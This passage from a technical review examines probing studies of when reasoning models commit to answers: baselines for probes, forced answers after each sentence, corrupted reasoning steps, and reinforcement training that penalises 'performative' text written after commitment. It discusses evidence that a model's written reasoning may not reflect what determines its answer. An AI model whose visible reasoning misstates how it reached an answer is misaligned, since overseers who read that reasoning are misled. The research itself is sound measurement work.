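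Their main task was DecisionDepth, a set of artificial puzzles, such as chains of rules, in which several candidates appear in the same role and in random order, so surface cues don't reveal the right one. Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted the puzzles with their hidden reasoning mode off, writing an explanation before an answer line. Han and colleagues kept only the traces that reached the right answer, and in each selected the token just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, provided the right one had not yet been mentioned. This left 353 Qwen traces, about a third of its correct ones.

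The probe compares a hidden state $x$ with a vector $a_k$ for each candidate's name:

$$s_k = (Ux) \cdot (V a_k)$$

The matrices $U$ and $V$ reduce each vector to four numbers, and the probe predicts the candidate with the highest score. The Qwen probe therefore has 20,480 weights, a small number chosen to limit what it can memorise.

The two targets need different baselines. With $K$ candidates, a random guess at the final answer is right $1/K$ of the time. The next mention is always a wrong candidate, so a probe that has learned only to avoid the right one would succeed $1/(K-1)$ of the time. With five candidates the baselines are 20% and 25%. The emission gap is the difference between the two gains over these baselines:

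$$\Delta_{\text{emit}} = \Bigl[\text{Acc}(M_t) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\tfrac{1}{K-1}\bigr]\Bigr] - \Bigl[\text{Acc}(F) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\tfrac{1}{K}\bigr]\Bigr]$$

The averages $\mathbb{E}$ are there because $K$ varies between puzzles. For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe found the next mention with accuracy 0.966 against a baseline of 0.234, a gain of 0.732. From the same states, it found the final answer with accuracy 0.221 against a baseline of 0.186, a gain of 0.035. The two gains differ by 0.697, or 0.696 if computed before rounding.

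| Model and task | Traces | Next mention (baseline) | Final answer (baseline) | Emission gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 353 | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 308 | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) | 0.575 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 379 | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) | 0.511 |

The logical deduction puzzles come from BIG-Bench Hard, a public collection of difficult tasks. A wrong candidate appeared before the right one in only 61 of those traces, fewer than Han and colleagues had required in advance, so the last row uses the first mention of a wrong candidate in each trace, whether it comes before or after the right one. The gap in that row differs slightly from what the other columns imply because the accuracies are medians over three training runs, while the gap comes from a single run.

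They also trained final-answer probes at different distances from where the model first writes the answer in its conclusion. On DecisionDepth, Qwen's accuracy was 0.182 sixteen tokens before that point, 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before. Two tokens after, it was down to 0.389. A study that sampled tokens just before the answer would find the answer highly readable, but that result would be very weak evidence of when the model worked it out.

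### Whether the probe missed the answer

The low score for the final answer might only mean that the probe is poor at detecting it. Han and colleagues tested this by adding a known signal, the right candidate's name vector, to each hidden state at three strengths and retraining the probe.

| Strength of the planted signal | Qwen3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.221 | 0.240 |
| About 1/30 | 0.249 | 0.217 |
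| 1/10 | 0.317 | 0.289 |
| Full | 0.975 | 0.867 |

The probe picked up a signal at a tenth of full strength in both models, so it can detect answers at these tokens. On the logical deduction puzzles it missed the same signal, scoring 0.177 against a baseline of 0.173, so the low final-answer score there is weaker evidence. The test used a signal in only one chosen direction. A model may store its answer in a form very different from the candidate's name, and the test doesn't cover that possibility.

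In a separate control, Han and colleagues trained four probes of increasing size, the largest with 6.3 million weights, to read the final answer from the hidden states before the model had written any explanation. Accuracy on the training puzzles rose from 0.300 to 0.959, but accuracy on new puzzles stayed between 0.157 and 0.193, around the baseline of 0.176, so the bigger probes had only memorised more. This control did not cover the tokens before a wrong candidate, where a larger probe might do better.

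Layer 32 is Qwen's last, where the hidden state has to determine the next token, so a high score for the next mention is expected there. But that score was already 0.906 at layer 20, while the score for the final answer stayed near its baseline at every layer tested. At layer 16, neither the next mention nor the final answer was readable.

These tokens may still hold a little information about the final answer. Han and colleagues counted the answer as readable only if accuracy was at least three standard errors above baseline, or about 0.25 for Qwen. Accuracy was 1.7 standard errors above baseline for Qwen and, by the same formula, about 2.1 for Llama, which would pass an ordinary 5% test. But Llama's score was lower with the weakest planted signal than with none, so differences of about 0.02 are probably noise.

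The simplest explanation for the low scores is that the models hadn't yet worked out the answer. Without writing an explanation, Llama got 17.8% of the puzzles right, about the same as guessing (17.9%). The puzzles therefore resemble parity and cycles, where no probe finds the answer early because the model can't produce it early. The experiment shows that a probe can read the next mention accurately even when it can't read the final answer. A test on MMLU is needed to tell whether the next mention explains the early readings there.

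### A case where the final answer is easier to read

Han and colleagues ran that test on Qwen3-8B, this time with its reasoning mode on, using an attention probe over the whole trace so far, like the one used on R1. They trained the probes on MMLU-Redux and tested them on 467 other MMLU questions. $F$ was the option the model finally chose, right or wrong, and $M_t$ was the first option letter to appear in the next 64 tokens. They used every token where $F$ and $M_t$ differed. The baseline for both was always guessing the most common letter.

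On tokens where the model was about to name an option other than its final answer, the final-answer probe gained 0.628 over its baseline at layer 22 and 0.576 at layer 31. The next-mention probe gained 0.230 and 0.173. The final-answer probe had the larger gain in all three training runs at both layers, the reverse of the order on DecisionDepth. From the reported figures, the final-answer probe was right at roughly 90% of these tokens and the next-mention probe at about 52%.

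The next mention is harder to predict than the final answer because it changes within a trace and the final answer doesn't. Even a predictor that always guessed the best single letter for each question would get only 57.7% of the next mentions right. The two gains are therefore not a fair measure of how much information the model holds about each target. The final answer still has the larger gain after each is divided by its largest possible value, at 0.868 compared with 0.324 for the next mention.

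Han and colleagues added several checks after seeing the result, and these make it unlikely that the final-answer probe relied on recent text. The probe gained 0.402 over the baseline even at tokens before the model had referred to any option letter. In the 242 questions that allowed the comparison, its accuracy was 0.731 before the model first named its eventual answer and 0.900 afterwards. Copying the last letter mentioned would have gained only 0.175. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer at 79.8% of tokens and the correct one at 11.5%, so it wasn't simply answering the questions itself.

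In at least one model, the final answer can be read from the trace even when the next option the model writes is a different one. This supports the early readings that Boppana and colleagues found on MMLU. Han and colleagues add that it still doesn't show when the model committed to its answer. The forecast argument explains why. Qwen3-8B got 78% of these questions right, so its answers, like R1's, may be largely predictable from the question alone.

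### Two attempts that did not settle the difference

DecisionDepth and MMLU gave opposite results, but the two experiments differed in the model, the task, the choice of tokens, the type of probe and whether the reasoning mode was on. To find out which of these mattered, Han and colleagues tried to run both Qwen models on both tasks with the same attention probe. The attempt failed on DecisionDepth, where only 2 of 12 next-mention probes for Qwen3.5-4B lowered their training loss, and one of the probes for Qwen3-8B ended with a higher loss than it started with at both layers. Under rules set beforehand, neither model got a result on this task.

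A probe's failure to train doesn't show that the information is missing. Here there is good reason to think it was present, because the smaller probe had read the next mention almost perfectly from Qwen3.5-4B on the same kind of puzzle.

Qwen3.5-4B gave results on MMLU only after Han and colleagues relaxed a rule that its preliminary runs had failed. At layer 19, the gain for the next mention was 0.356 lower than the gain for the final answer, close to the difference for Qwen3-8B. So for the same model, the gain was higher for the next mention on DecisionDepth and for the final answer on MMLU. A difference between models is therefore unlikely to explain the reversal, which could still come from the task, the tokens, the probe or the reasoning mode.

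The other attempt, by Han and colleagues, was closer to the original R1 experiment, but it did not reproduce an early readable answer. They ran the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen on 1,000 MMLU-Redux questions, and it finished 670 of them within 4,096 tokens. Their probe averaged over a window of only 64 tokens. A quarter of the way through the trace, the probe matched the final answer 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always choosing the most common letter. At the end of the trace, it matched 91.5% of the time.

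Some of this was to be expected, since Boppana and colleagues also found the distilled 7B model's answers much less readable early on than the full R1's. But their probe on that model still started above chance, so the 64-token window is a likely cause. A probe limited to the latest 64 tokens can't use the question or the opening paragraphs, where an attention probe over the whole trace might find the answer. Han and colleagues call their probe the weaker one and don't treat the result as a contradiction.

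In the same setting, just before the first wrong option, the window probe predicted the next mention with an accuracy of 0.794 and the final answer with an accuracy of 0.303. However, probes trained on shuffled next-mention labels scored 0.426, well above the expected one third, because the model tends to go through options in order. A probe can exploit that order without learning anything from the hidden state. Han and colleagues therefore drew no conclusion, and the gap between 0.794 and 0.303 shouldn't count as a replication on a reasoning model.

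### What to report before speaking of commitment

The oldest requirement is to check whether a probe detects information in the hidden states or memorises the labels itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this for probes that label parts of speech. Their control task gave every word a fixed random label, so a probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did almost equally well on the real task, but the larger one could memorise far more. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reports more generally that linear probes tend to be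 selective and nonlinear ones tend not to be.

A probe on a reasoning trace can use position as a shortcut, because many labels become more common late in the trace. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* shows one way to control for this. Its probes predict whether a hidden state will recover the answer when inserted into another run, which later states usually do less often than earlier ones. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The probes beat the shuffled control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, so they detected more than position.

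A study also has to report how well a predictor could do without the hidden states. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that must decide whether to intervene or stay silent, and compares its probes with a classifier that uses only word frequencies in the prompt. Before the model reasons, the probes beat this classifier only modestly, so most of the apparent early decision was predictable from the input. After the reasoning, they beat it by a wide margin. Comparing attempts at the same question controls for question difficulty, which was enough to explain a high pooled score in Bulut's experiments. The labels need checking too. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026), a study of corrupted reasoning, better labels cut a probe's accuracy from 99.9% to 75.0%.

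Choosing the right baseline can be hard. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, searched for signs that a model represents paths it doesn't take, using pairs of artificial worlds that differ in which unchosen path continues. A probe has to name path B in one world and path C in the other. A probe that always gives opposite answers for the two worlds would get both right half the time without any information, so the 25% expected from two independent guesses is the wrong baseline. Sion found this by simulating probes that had nothing to detect, and instead scored each world separately against 50%. The result was 52.1%, indistinguishable from guessing.

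Even with a sound probe and a fair baseline, a study still has to show that the signal concerns the final answer. Han and colleagues recommend training a second probe on the next mention at the same tokens, with its own baseline, a shuffled-label control and a random-position control. They also recommend checking that the probe can detect a planted signal before interpreting a failure to find one, and fixing the thresholds in advance.

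Even a final-answer signal that passes all of these tests only predicts the answer. Before claiming that the model has committed to one, Dalton proposes comparing the probe with the model's own preference between answers, checking whether that preference persists at every later point, and intervening on the model. Another check is to restart the model many times from the same point. Interventions also need their own checks. Han and colleagues tried to steer the model along the direction their probe had learned, but they couldn't change the answer even at the place where the model writes it, so they drew no conclusion. They later swapped whole hidden states, which often changed the next answer the model mentioned but almost never the final one.

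The R1 experiments meet part of this standard because they include a random-label control, held-out questions and forced answers. Boppana and colleagues did not train a probe on the next mention or a classifier on the text. They also did not sample repeatedly, which they think may take too much compute for models this large and traces this long, so their results don't show how often R1 would reach a different answer if restarted from the same paragraph.

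## Cutting or corrupting the reasoning text

A probe's forecast can stay steadily high even when the model needs its later reasoning to reach the answer. To find out what that reasoning contributes, researchers have to interfere with it. They can cut the trace short, insert errors, or train the model to write less of it, and then see whether the answer changes.

### A forced answer after every sentence

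Scalena and colleagues cut reasoning traces after every sentence and forced an answer at each cut. They used gpt-oss-20b (a smaller relative of GPT-OSS 120B), Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 4 26B. The questions came from MATH-500 (500 competition problems), AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles).

For a trace of $n$ sentences they built $n+1$ inputs. Input $X_i$ contains the question, the first $i$ sentences, the marker that ends the trace and the words "Therefore, the final answer is". The step confidence is the probability of the answer the model then prefers, measured on the answer's first token:

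$$p_i = \max_a P(a \mid X_i)$$

A sentence counts as "no guess" unless this confidence is past the midpoint between $p_0$ and $p_n$. Past the midpoint, the sentence is a "final guess" if the forced answer matches the answer after the full trace, and a "mid-guess" otherwise.

The commitment boundary $i^*$ is the sentence with the largest gain in confidence:

$$\Delta_i = p_i - p_{i-1}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i \Delta_i$$

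Suppose the confidence runs 0.30, 0.32, 0.31, 0.85, 0.92. The gains are 0.02, −0.01, 0.54 and 0.07, so the boundary is the third sentence, and its gain is almost eight times the next largest.

Every trace has a largest gain, even if confidence climbs steadily, so the formula alone can't show that commitment is sudden. The evidence for sudden commitment comes from gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, where the largest gain was a median of 4.6 times the second largest (95% interval 4.3 to 4.9, from 3,119 traces). Most step confidences were also close either to the level before any reasoning or to the level after all of it.

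The formula above uses the probability of whichever answer is ahead, so the largest gain could belong to a guess that the model later drops. An appendix instead treats $p_i$ as the probability of the final answer's first token. The problem seems not to have occurred in the AIME traces of gpt-oss-20b, where the text up to the boundary always reproduced the final answer.

The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in Gemma 4's traces, depending on the question set, and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b's. Confidence then stayed above the threshold to the end in every trace. Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

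Before the boundary, the models often changed their answers. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b traces with at least one mid-guess averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. The model often repeated the same wrong guesses when it attempted a question again. The median overlap between two traces, measured as the guesses they shared divided by all distinct guesses in either, was 0.71. Words such as "wait" and "but" opened sentences about equally often before and after the boundary, so these words alone don't show whether the model has settled on an answer.

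### Traces the method leaves out

Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace where the model was already right without reasoning, or where its confidence in the correct answer rose by less than 0.5 over the whole trace. They say that these filters bias their sample towards problems on which reasoning helps. The figure of 4.6 comes from 3,119 traces. Sixteen samples for each of 500 questions would give 8,000, so filtering probably removed more than half.

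The first filter excludes the questions on which early answers are most common. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B got 78.8% of MMLU questions right without reasoning, all of which this filter would remove. Reasoning may still have an effect on such questions. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports that for two-thirds of forecasting questions, reasoning raised the probability of the candidate that was already most likely.

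The second filter requires confidence in the correct answer to rise by at least 0.5, so every remaining trace ends with that answer in the lead. This excludes traces in which the model had the right answer and then switched to a wrong one, which are cases where late text changes the outcome.

Successful late corrections remain in the sample, but they usually move the boundary. If the model is heading confidently toward 70 as its answer, finds a mistake and changes to 49, the jump to 49 is likely to be the largest gain, or at least the last large one. Most of the text after a boundary will therefore be checks that found nothing wrong, and those leave the answer unchanged whether or not they could have caught an error.

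Another filter removes traces where two answers share a first token, as 49 and 420 do when the first token is 4. Such collisions affected about 9% of traces on average, but 57% of the 90 Gemma 4 traces on AIME, leaving at most 39.

### Model family and difficulty

Boppana and colleagues found that question difficulty was decisive. On the easier MMLU questions, they could read R1's answers long before its text revealed them, but on the harder GPQA questions they could not. Scalena and colleagues found that the position of the boundary depended mainly on the model family, which conflicts less with the first finding than it seems to.

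One difference was the range of difficulty. MMLU was the easiest set in the R1 comparison, while Scalena and colleagues used no recall questions and filtered out the easiest questions from the sets they did use. Without those easy questions, difficulty had less chance to affect their results.

They also measured different things. The boundary's position is a share of the trace's length, so it depends on how much the model writes after reaching the answer. Suppose two models each need 300 tokens to reach the answer. If one then writes 100 more and the other 1,200, their boundaries fall at 75% and 20%, even though the question was equally hard for both. How long a model keeps checking its answer depends largely on its training. The performativity rate compares how quickly a probe and a text monitor improve, and is less sensitive to how much the model writes after reaching the answer.

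Some of each study's effect also appears in the other. In one, GPT-OSS had a much higher performativity rate than R1 on the same GPQA questions. In the other, the boundary for gpt-oss-20b moved by 25 percentage points between question sets.

### Wrong numbers before and after the boundary

If the later text has no effect, errors in it shouldn't change the answer. Scalena and colleagues tested this on gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces by adding a random nonzero integer between −5 and 5 to a chosen share of the numbers. They then forced the model to answer and counted how often its answer matched the original.

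| Share of numbers changed | Changes before the boundary, later text removed | Changes after the boundary, whole trace kept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The two conditions differ in more than where the errors were. When the errors came before the boundary, the researchers removed everything after it, so the model had no later text in which to notice or repair the damage. When the errors came after the boundary, the model still had the whole correct derivation to copy from. A fairer comparison would damage the early text and either keep the original later text or let the model continue writing.

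Part of the loss in the first condition could also come from changes to the answer itself. The boundary sentence is a likely place for the model to state its answer, and changing 20% of the numbers would alter a single mention in about one run in five. If the model copied the altered number, this alone could account for about half of the 39-point loss.

The second condition is more informative. Changing a fifth of the later numbers altered only 5% of answers, but changing half of them altered 28%, so the model evidently uses this text, at least when it contradicts what came before. The test supports the claim that the later text didn't need to be intact for the model to give the same answer, but not the stronger claim that the text has no influence.

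### Stopping at the boundary

Finding the boundary by brute force requires a forced answer after every sentence, so Scalena and colleagues trained probes to detect it as the model writes. The probe takes the hidden state at the end of each recent sentence and outputs one of the three stages. They call the stages linearly decodable, but the probe has a ReLU between two sets of weights, so it is not strictly linear. They trained it only on MATH-500 and stopped the trace after two "final guess" outputs in a row.

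| Model | Questions | Stopped before the boundary | Never stopped | Median tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | MATH-500 | 6% | 0% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-20b | The other three sets | 3–20% | 0% | 6–35% |
| Gemma 4 26B | MATH-500 | 16% | 25% | 55% |
| Gemma 4 26B | The other three sets | 0% | 1–2% | 40–44% |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 2% | 0% | 48% |
| Qwen3-14B | The other three sets | 0–21% | 0–2% | 13–55% |

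Scalena and colleagues also report that the probe detects the boundary within two sentences in most traces, with rates such as 92% and 98%. But these rates and the rates of stopping early and never stopping add up to about 100%. The median delay on MATH-500 was 9% to 30% of the trace, which is far more than two sentences unless the trace is short. The detection rate therefore probably counts any stop at or after the boundary, however late.

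The abstract gives a saving of up to 55% with negligible loss, while the conclusion gives up to 35%. The loss depends on how cautious the stopping rule is. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b got 80% of questions right with full traces. Stopping at the first "final guess" saved 39% of tokens and kept 89% of that accuracy, a drop of about nine points. Waiting for five in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. On ZebraLogic, the same probe saved only 6% of tokens, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

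The probe beat a rule that cuts every trace at the same fraction of its length, so it detects something about the individual trace. But its training labels came from forced answering, so it shares any bias in that method. Scalena and colleagues also note that forcing the most likely answer misses sentences that shift probability between answers without changing which answer is most likely, and that the method may not suit tasks with tools, where there may be no single final answer.

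Commitment is not always this abrupt. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures how much each step changes the expected outcome of a trace. It reports that models without a reasoning mode reached wrong answers by a sudden climb in 48% to 56% of cases and by a gradual one in 39% to 46%. When the prompt included a hint about the answer, most traces had no step that durably changed the expected outcome by at least 0.1.

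### Steps where the readout stays still

Forced answers come from the model's output. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, instead read the hidden states with the logit lens, which sends them straight through the model's output matrix. They tested nine models on seven benchmarks. At each step $t$ they recorded $p_t$, the probability the lens gives to the correct answer, and $w_t$, which is 1 if the correct answer has appeared anywhere in the text so far and 0 otherwise. Their alignment score is the share of steps where the two agree:

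$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\,\mathbf{1}[p_t > 0.3] = w_t\,\bigr]$$

The average was 61.9%, but it varied between tasks, from 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a set of questions about paths through a graph, to 91.6% for the distilled Qwen 7B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Li and colleagues found no significant difference among the four main models. These results support Boppana and colleagues on the importance of the task.

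The agreement score is hard to interpret. The lens and the text can disagree because the lens detects the answer before the text states it, or because the text states the answer while the lens reading stays low. On MMLU-Pro, the answer generally appeared in the text first. High agreement can also be uninformative. If a ten-step trace states the answer only in the last step, a lens whose reading never rises above 0.3 would still score 90%, because it matches the text on the first nine steps.

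On ProsQA, the models answered almost no questions correctly without reasoning, yet the lens often showed the answer well before it appeared in the text. Han and colleagues' objection applies here, because the lens would show the same thing if the model were only about to mention that answer as a candidate.

Li and colleagues sorted 168,302 disagreements into five overlapping types. They classed 58.0% as "confabulated steps", which they interpret as text the model writes after its answer has settled. A step counts as confabulated if it meets two conditions:

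$$\text{lens and text disagree}, \qquad \text{change in } p_t < 0.02$$

Neither condition requires $p_t$ to be high, so a step also counts as confabulated if the text has stated the answer and the lens stays near zero. This is a clear problem for Gemma 3 27B. Its architecture compresses the output probabilities, so the detectors for the other types rarely fired, and all 5,880 of its disagreements were classified as confabulated. Across all models, 85% of confabulated steps came from traces where the lens had not found the answer two or more steps before the text. Most of those steps seem unlikely to follow from an early decision.

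To show that the steps are empty, Li and colleagues examined 1,704 of them from 314 traces. The leading answer did not change in any of them, and they argue that genuine checking would occasionally have changed it. But the lack of changes follows in part from how they chose the steps. An answer with a probability of 0.85 must still lead if that probability moves by less than 0.02. A check that overturned the answer would make $p_t$ jump, which would put the step in a different category, "hidden reasoning". The average probability in the sample was 0.851, so for most of these steps no other result was possible.

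In 90.1% of the steps, the probability moved by less than 0.001, far below the definition's limit of 0.02. The lens's reading therefore barely changes during most of these steps, but the same would be true if a step checked and confirmed an answer already at 99%.

Li and colleagues then took 2,088 traces in which only this category occurred, cut each one at the confabulated step where the probability of the correct answer peaked, and made the model answer. Accuracy was 2.8 points higher than after a cut within two steps of that point, and 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step.

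Selection again explains some of this, because the researchers picked the step where the lens gave the correct answer its highest probability. The forced answer there should be right unusually often, while the random cuts include early ones, before the model had worked anything out. To show that the remaining text was useless, they would have to compare answers forced at the chosen step with answers given after the full trace.

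The advantage over neighbouring steps also varied by task. It was about eight points on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks (logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects), but −0.3 points on MATH-500 and −0.6 on GPQA. Li and colleagues acknowledge that on MATH-500 and GPQA the cut may remove real computation. On PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems, the advantage was −4.5 points, though that could be chance (p = 0.10).

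A separate result fits the sudden jumps that Scalena and colleagues found. In 73 traces where $p_t$ rose sharply, cutting just after the rise did better than cutting just before it, by 16.4 points relative to the neighbouring cuts (p = 0.027). The sentence where $p_t$ jumps seems to supply something the answer needs.

In their best-controlled test, donor corruption, Li and colleagues kept the whole trace except for one step, which they replaced with text of the same length from another trace, and then forced an answer. Over 1,733 traces, replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, while replacing a nearby or random step lowered it by about 2 points. The difference was significant but small, and the 2-point drop shows how little any single step matters. A model can often recover what it needs from the other steps, so this test doesn't establish that the replaced text is "actively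 ignored", as they put it. On PrOntoQA, replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

More text could also help the same models. After a model's first attempt, Li and colleagues added a sentence telling it to verify each step and let it continue, using 40 questions per benchmark. Qwen 3.5 9B, which had the highest share of confabulated steps (75.4%) apart from Gemma 3 27B, gained 20 points on average. Its GPQA score rose from 10% to 62.5%, but 10% is far below guessing, so many first attempts probably contained no readable answer. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 87.5% to 65% on PrOntoQA.

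Li and colleagues also report that alignment tends to be lower where reasoning improves accuracy more, with a correlation of −0.42 across 35 combinations of model and benchmark. Without ProsQA the correlation is +0.09, so the finding depends on that one benchmark. Their comparison of distilled R1 models with the original Qwen models also depends heavily on one benchmark. At 32 billion parameters, alignment fell by 10.6 points on average, but by only 1.2 without MMLU-Pro.

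### One wrong step, and a chance to recover

Forcing an answer straight after the damage gives a model no chance to repair it. Jia and Mu instead took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model write the rest. Some changes were numerical, such as turning a 2 into a 7, and others were verbal, such as confidently asserting a wrong option. They put the error a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the reasoning.

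Each of the 21,238 continuations from Gemma 2 9B had one of three outcomes. The model could ignore the error and still get the right answer, notice it and correct it in writing, or follow it to a wrong answer. This table shows how often models followed the error:

| Benchmark | Gemma's original accuracy | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Distilled Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
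| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama followed the error more often when the questions were harder for them. Jia and Mu describe a transition from decorative reasoning, which the model can do without, to load-bearing reasoning, which determines the answer.

At first, only GSM8K had numerical errors, so the type of error might have caused the difference. Jia and Mu tested the missing combinations. Verbal errors on GSM8K misled Gemma 6.5% of the time. Numerical errors on multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard misled it 64.5% of the time, sixteen times the rate for numerical errors on GSM8K. In a regression on all 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and error type for 0.8%.

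These percentages divide up only the variation that the regression explains, and don't show how much it leaves unexplained. The factor of sixteen also depends on one subtask. Numerical errors misled Gemma only 18.9% of the time on logical expressions and 16.2% on counting objects, somewhat less often than verbal errors did. Jia and Mu's cleanest evidence comes from MMLU, where the format and the errors stayed the same across 29 subjects. Gemma followed the error 7.5% of the time in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts.

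The model was more likely to follow errors placed earlier in the reasoning. Across all benchmarks, it followed 33.5% of errors placed a quarter of the way through and 22.5% of those placed three-quarters through. Some of the difference arises because a later error leaves fewer steps to go wrong, but the difference also fits the idea that the answer becomes harder to change as the model writes.

The only reasoning model in the study is the distilled Qwen 7B, and Jia and Mu tested it differently, by changing the numbered steps it writes *after* its reasoning trace. By then the model has usually worked out the answer, and it can easily ignore the error if it can still read the undamaged trace. The low rates in the last column therefore provide little evidence about errors inside a reasoning trace. Jia and Mu attribute them to self-checking habits the model acquired in training. That may be right,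 but checking it would require a test on the trace itself.

If a model ignores an error in a step, that doesn't prove the step was useless, either. On GSM8K, Gemma ignored 94.5% of errors, but it still had the question and all the earlier steps, so it could have recomputed the damaged line from them.

### How the labels changed the probe's score

Jia and Mu also trained probes to predict which of the three outcomes would follow. Their first labels came from keyword rules, which counted a continuation as self-correction if it contained words such as "wait" or "actually". Some of the inserted errors contained such words, so the labels partly recorded which kind of error the researchers had inserted. A probe predicted these labels with 99.9% accuracy. After Claude Haiku, an Anthropic model, relabelled the ambiguous cases, the same kind of probe on the same hidden states reached 75.0%. Always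 choosing the most common outcome would have scored about 67%.

Even among the better labels, the distinction between correcting an error and just passing over it is uncertain, because it depends heavily on the wording of the judge's instructions. With four different instructions, the share of recovered answers labelled "ignored" ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. It is much clearer whether a model followed the error, and two human annotators agreed on this for all 500 continuations they labelled.

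The annotators found that automatic scoring had marked some right answers on BIG-Bench Hard as wrong. In a random sample of 60 continuations from all three benchmarks, they judged that Gemma followed the error in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% by the original labels. The figures were 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, so the benchmarks stay in the same order but the difference shrinks.

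A probe can predict the outcome without giving any control over it. Jia and Mu added the probe's direction to Gemma's hidden states at various strengths, in 11,556 generations. The model still ignored every error it had ignored before and still followed about 94% of those it had followed, about the same as with random directions. With a combination of eight directions at the highest strength, 14 of 57 continuations that had followed the error no longer did so, while the rest barely changed.

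### Training a model to write less after committing

If the text after commitment is useless, a model trained to leave it out should be just as accurate. Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, tried this. They define the commitment point as the first step after which a forced answer is correct:

$$c = \min\{t : F(x, y_{1:t}) = a^*\}$$

Here $F$ is the forced answer to question $x$ after steps 1 to $t$, and $a^*$ is the correct answer. All later text counts as "theater". They trained an attention probe to recognise it from the hidden states of the original model, which they kept frozen. Then they trained a copy with reinforcement learning, sampling eight attempts per question and rewarding the correct ones. If the probe's average output $\bar{p}$ for an attempt reached a threshold $\tau$, the attempt earned nothing, even if its answer was right:

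$$\tilde{r} = \mathbf{1}[\bar{p} < \tau]\; r$$

A comparison model had the same training without the filter. The share of theater below comes from the frozen probe with a cutoff of 0.9. The accuracies are for the final models, which always chose the most likely next token.

| Task | Theater without filter | Theater with filter | Accuracy without filter | Accuracy with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
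| GSM8K | 0.6% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 83.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 26.7% | 7.6% | 21.4% | 18.3% |
| Tool use | 52.7% | 46.8% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| MMLU-Redux | 1.6% | 0.8% | 62.4% | 62.4% |

Parekh and Goyal summarise this as an 11% to 100% reduction in theater with accuracy preserved or improved. The reduction is convincing only for LiveCodeBench. On GSM8K, 0.6% of 500 answers is three answers, and for tool use the confidence intervals overlap. Their main table shows accuracy on LiveCodeBench rising from 30% to 37%, but these are the best scores each model reached during training, with randomly sampled answers. In the final models, the number of problems solved fell from 28 to 24 out of 131. Parekh and Goyal report both results and say that the conclusion depends on the protocol. The four-problem drop could be chance. The rise in accuracy on GSM8K is larger, but its confidence intervals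 overlap too.

The filtered model's reasoning was only modestly shorter on GSM8K (19%), tool use (18%) and LiveCodeBench (4%), and it was 5% longer on MMLU-Redux. A model trained with a direct penalty on length wrote the shortest reasoning on LiveCodeBench, and the probe classed more of its output as theater (37.4%). That model solved 30 problems, two more than the unfiltered model.

Parekh and Goyal used the same probe to shape the training and to measure the result, so they also asked GPT-4.1 to judge 100 LiveCodeBench attempts from each model without seeing the probe's scores. GPT-4.1 rated 73% of the filtered model's attempts as faithful, compared with 49% of the unfiltered model's, which suggests that the change is visible in the text.

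The commitment point may be too early, because the first correct forced answer can be a lucky guess. With four options, five independent random guesses would include the right one 76% of the time. The reply could also run to 64 tokens, enough for a little more reasoning. Dalton, by contrast, discards replies that resume the calculation, and counts an answer as settled only when every later forced answer is also right.

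The addition problems in Dalton's study show how much the definition of commitment matters. Olmo could solve nearly all of them before any reasoning, few in the middle of the trace and most at the end. Parekh and Goyal's definition would probably put commitment near the start of these traces, while Dalton's puts it near the end. Scalena and colleagues would have excluded nearly all of these problems, because Olmo got them right without reasoning.

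The definition also links theater to success, because a trace in which no forced answer is ever correct has no commitment point and is assigned zero theater by convention. A probe trained on such labels can therefore score well partly by detecting that an attempt will succeed. On LiveCodeBench, about 33% of attempts in the top third of theater scores were correct, compared with about 9% in the bottom third. Parekh and Goyal call this a "confidence ritual", in which the model performs after it has the solution, but the labels alone would produce some of the same pattern.

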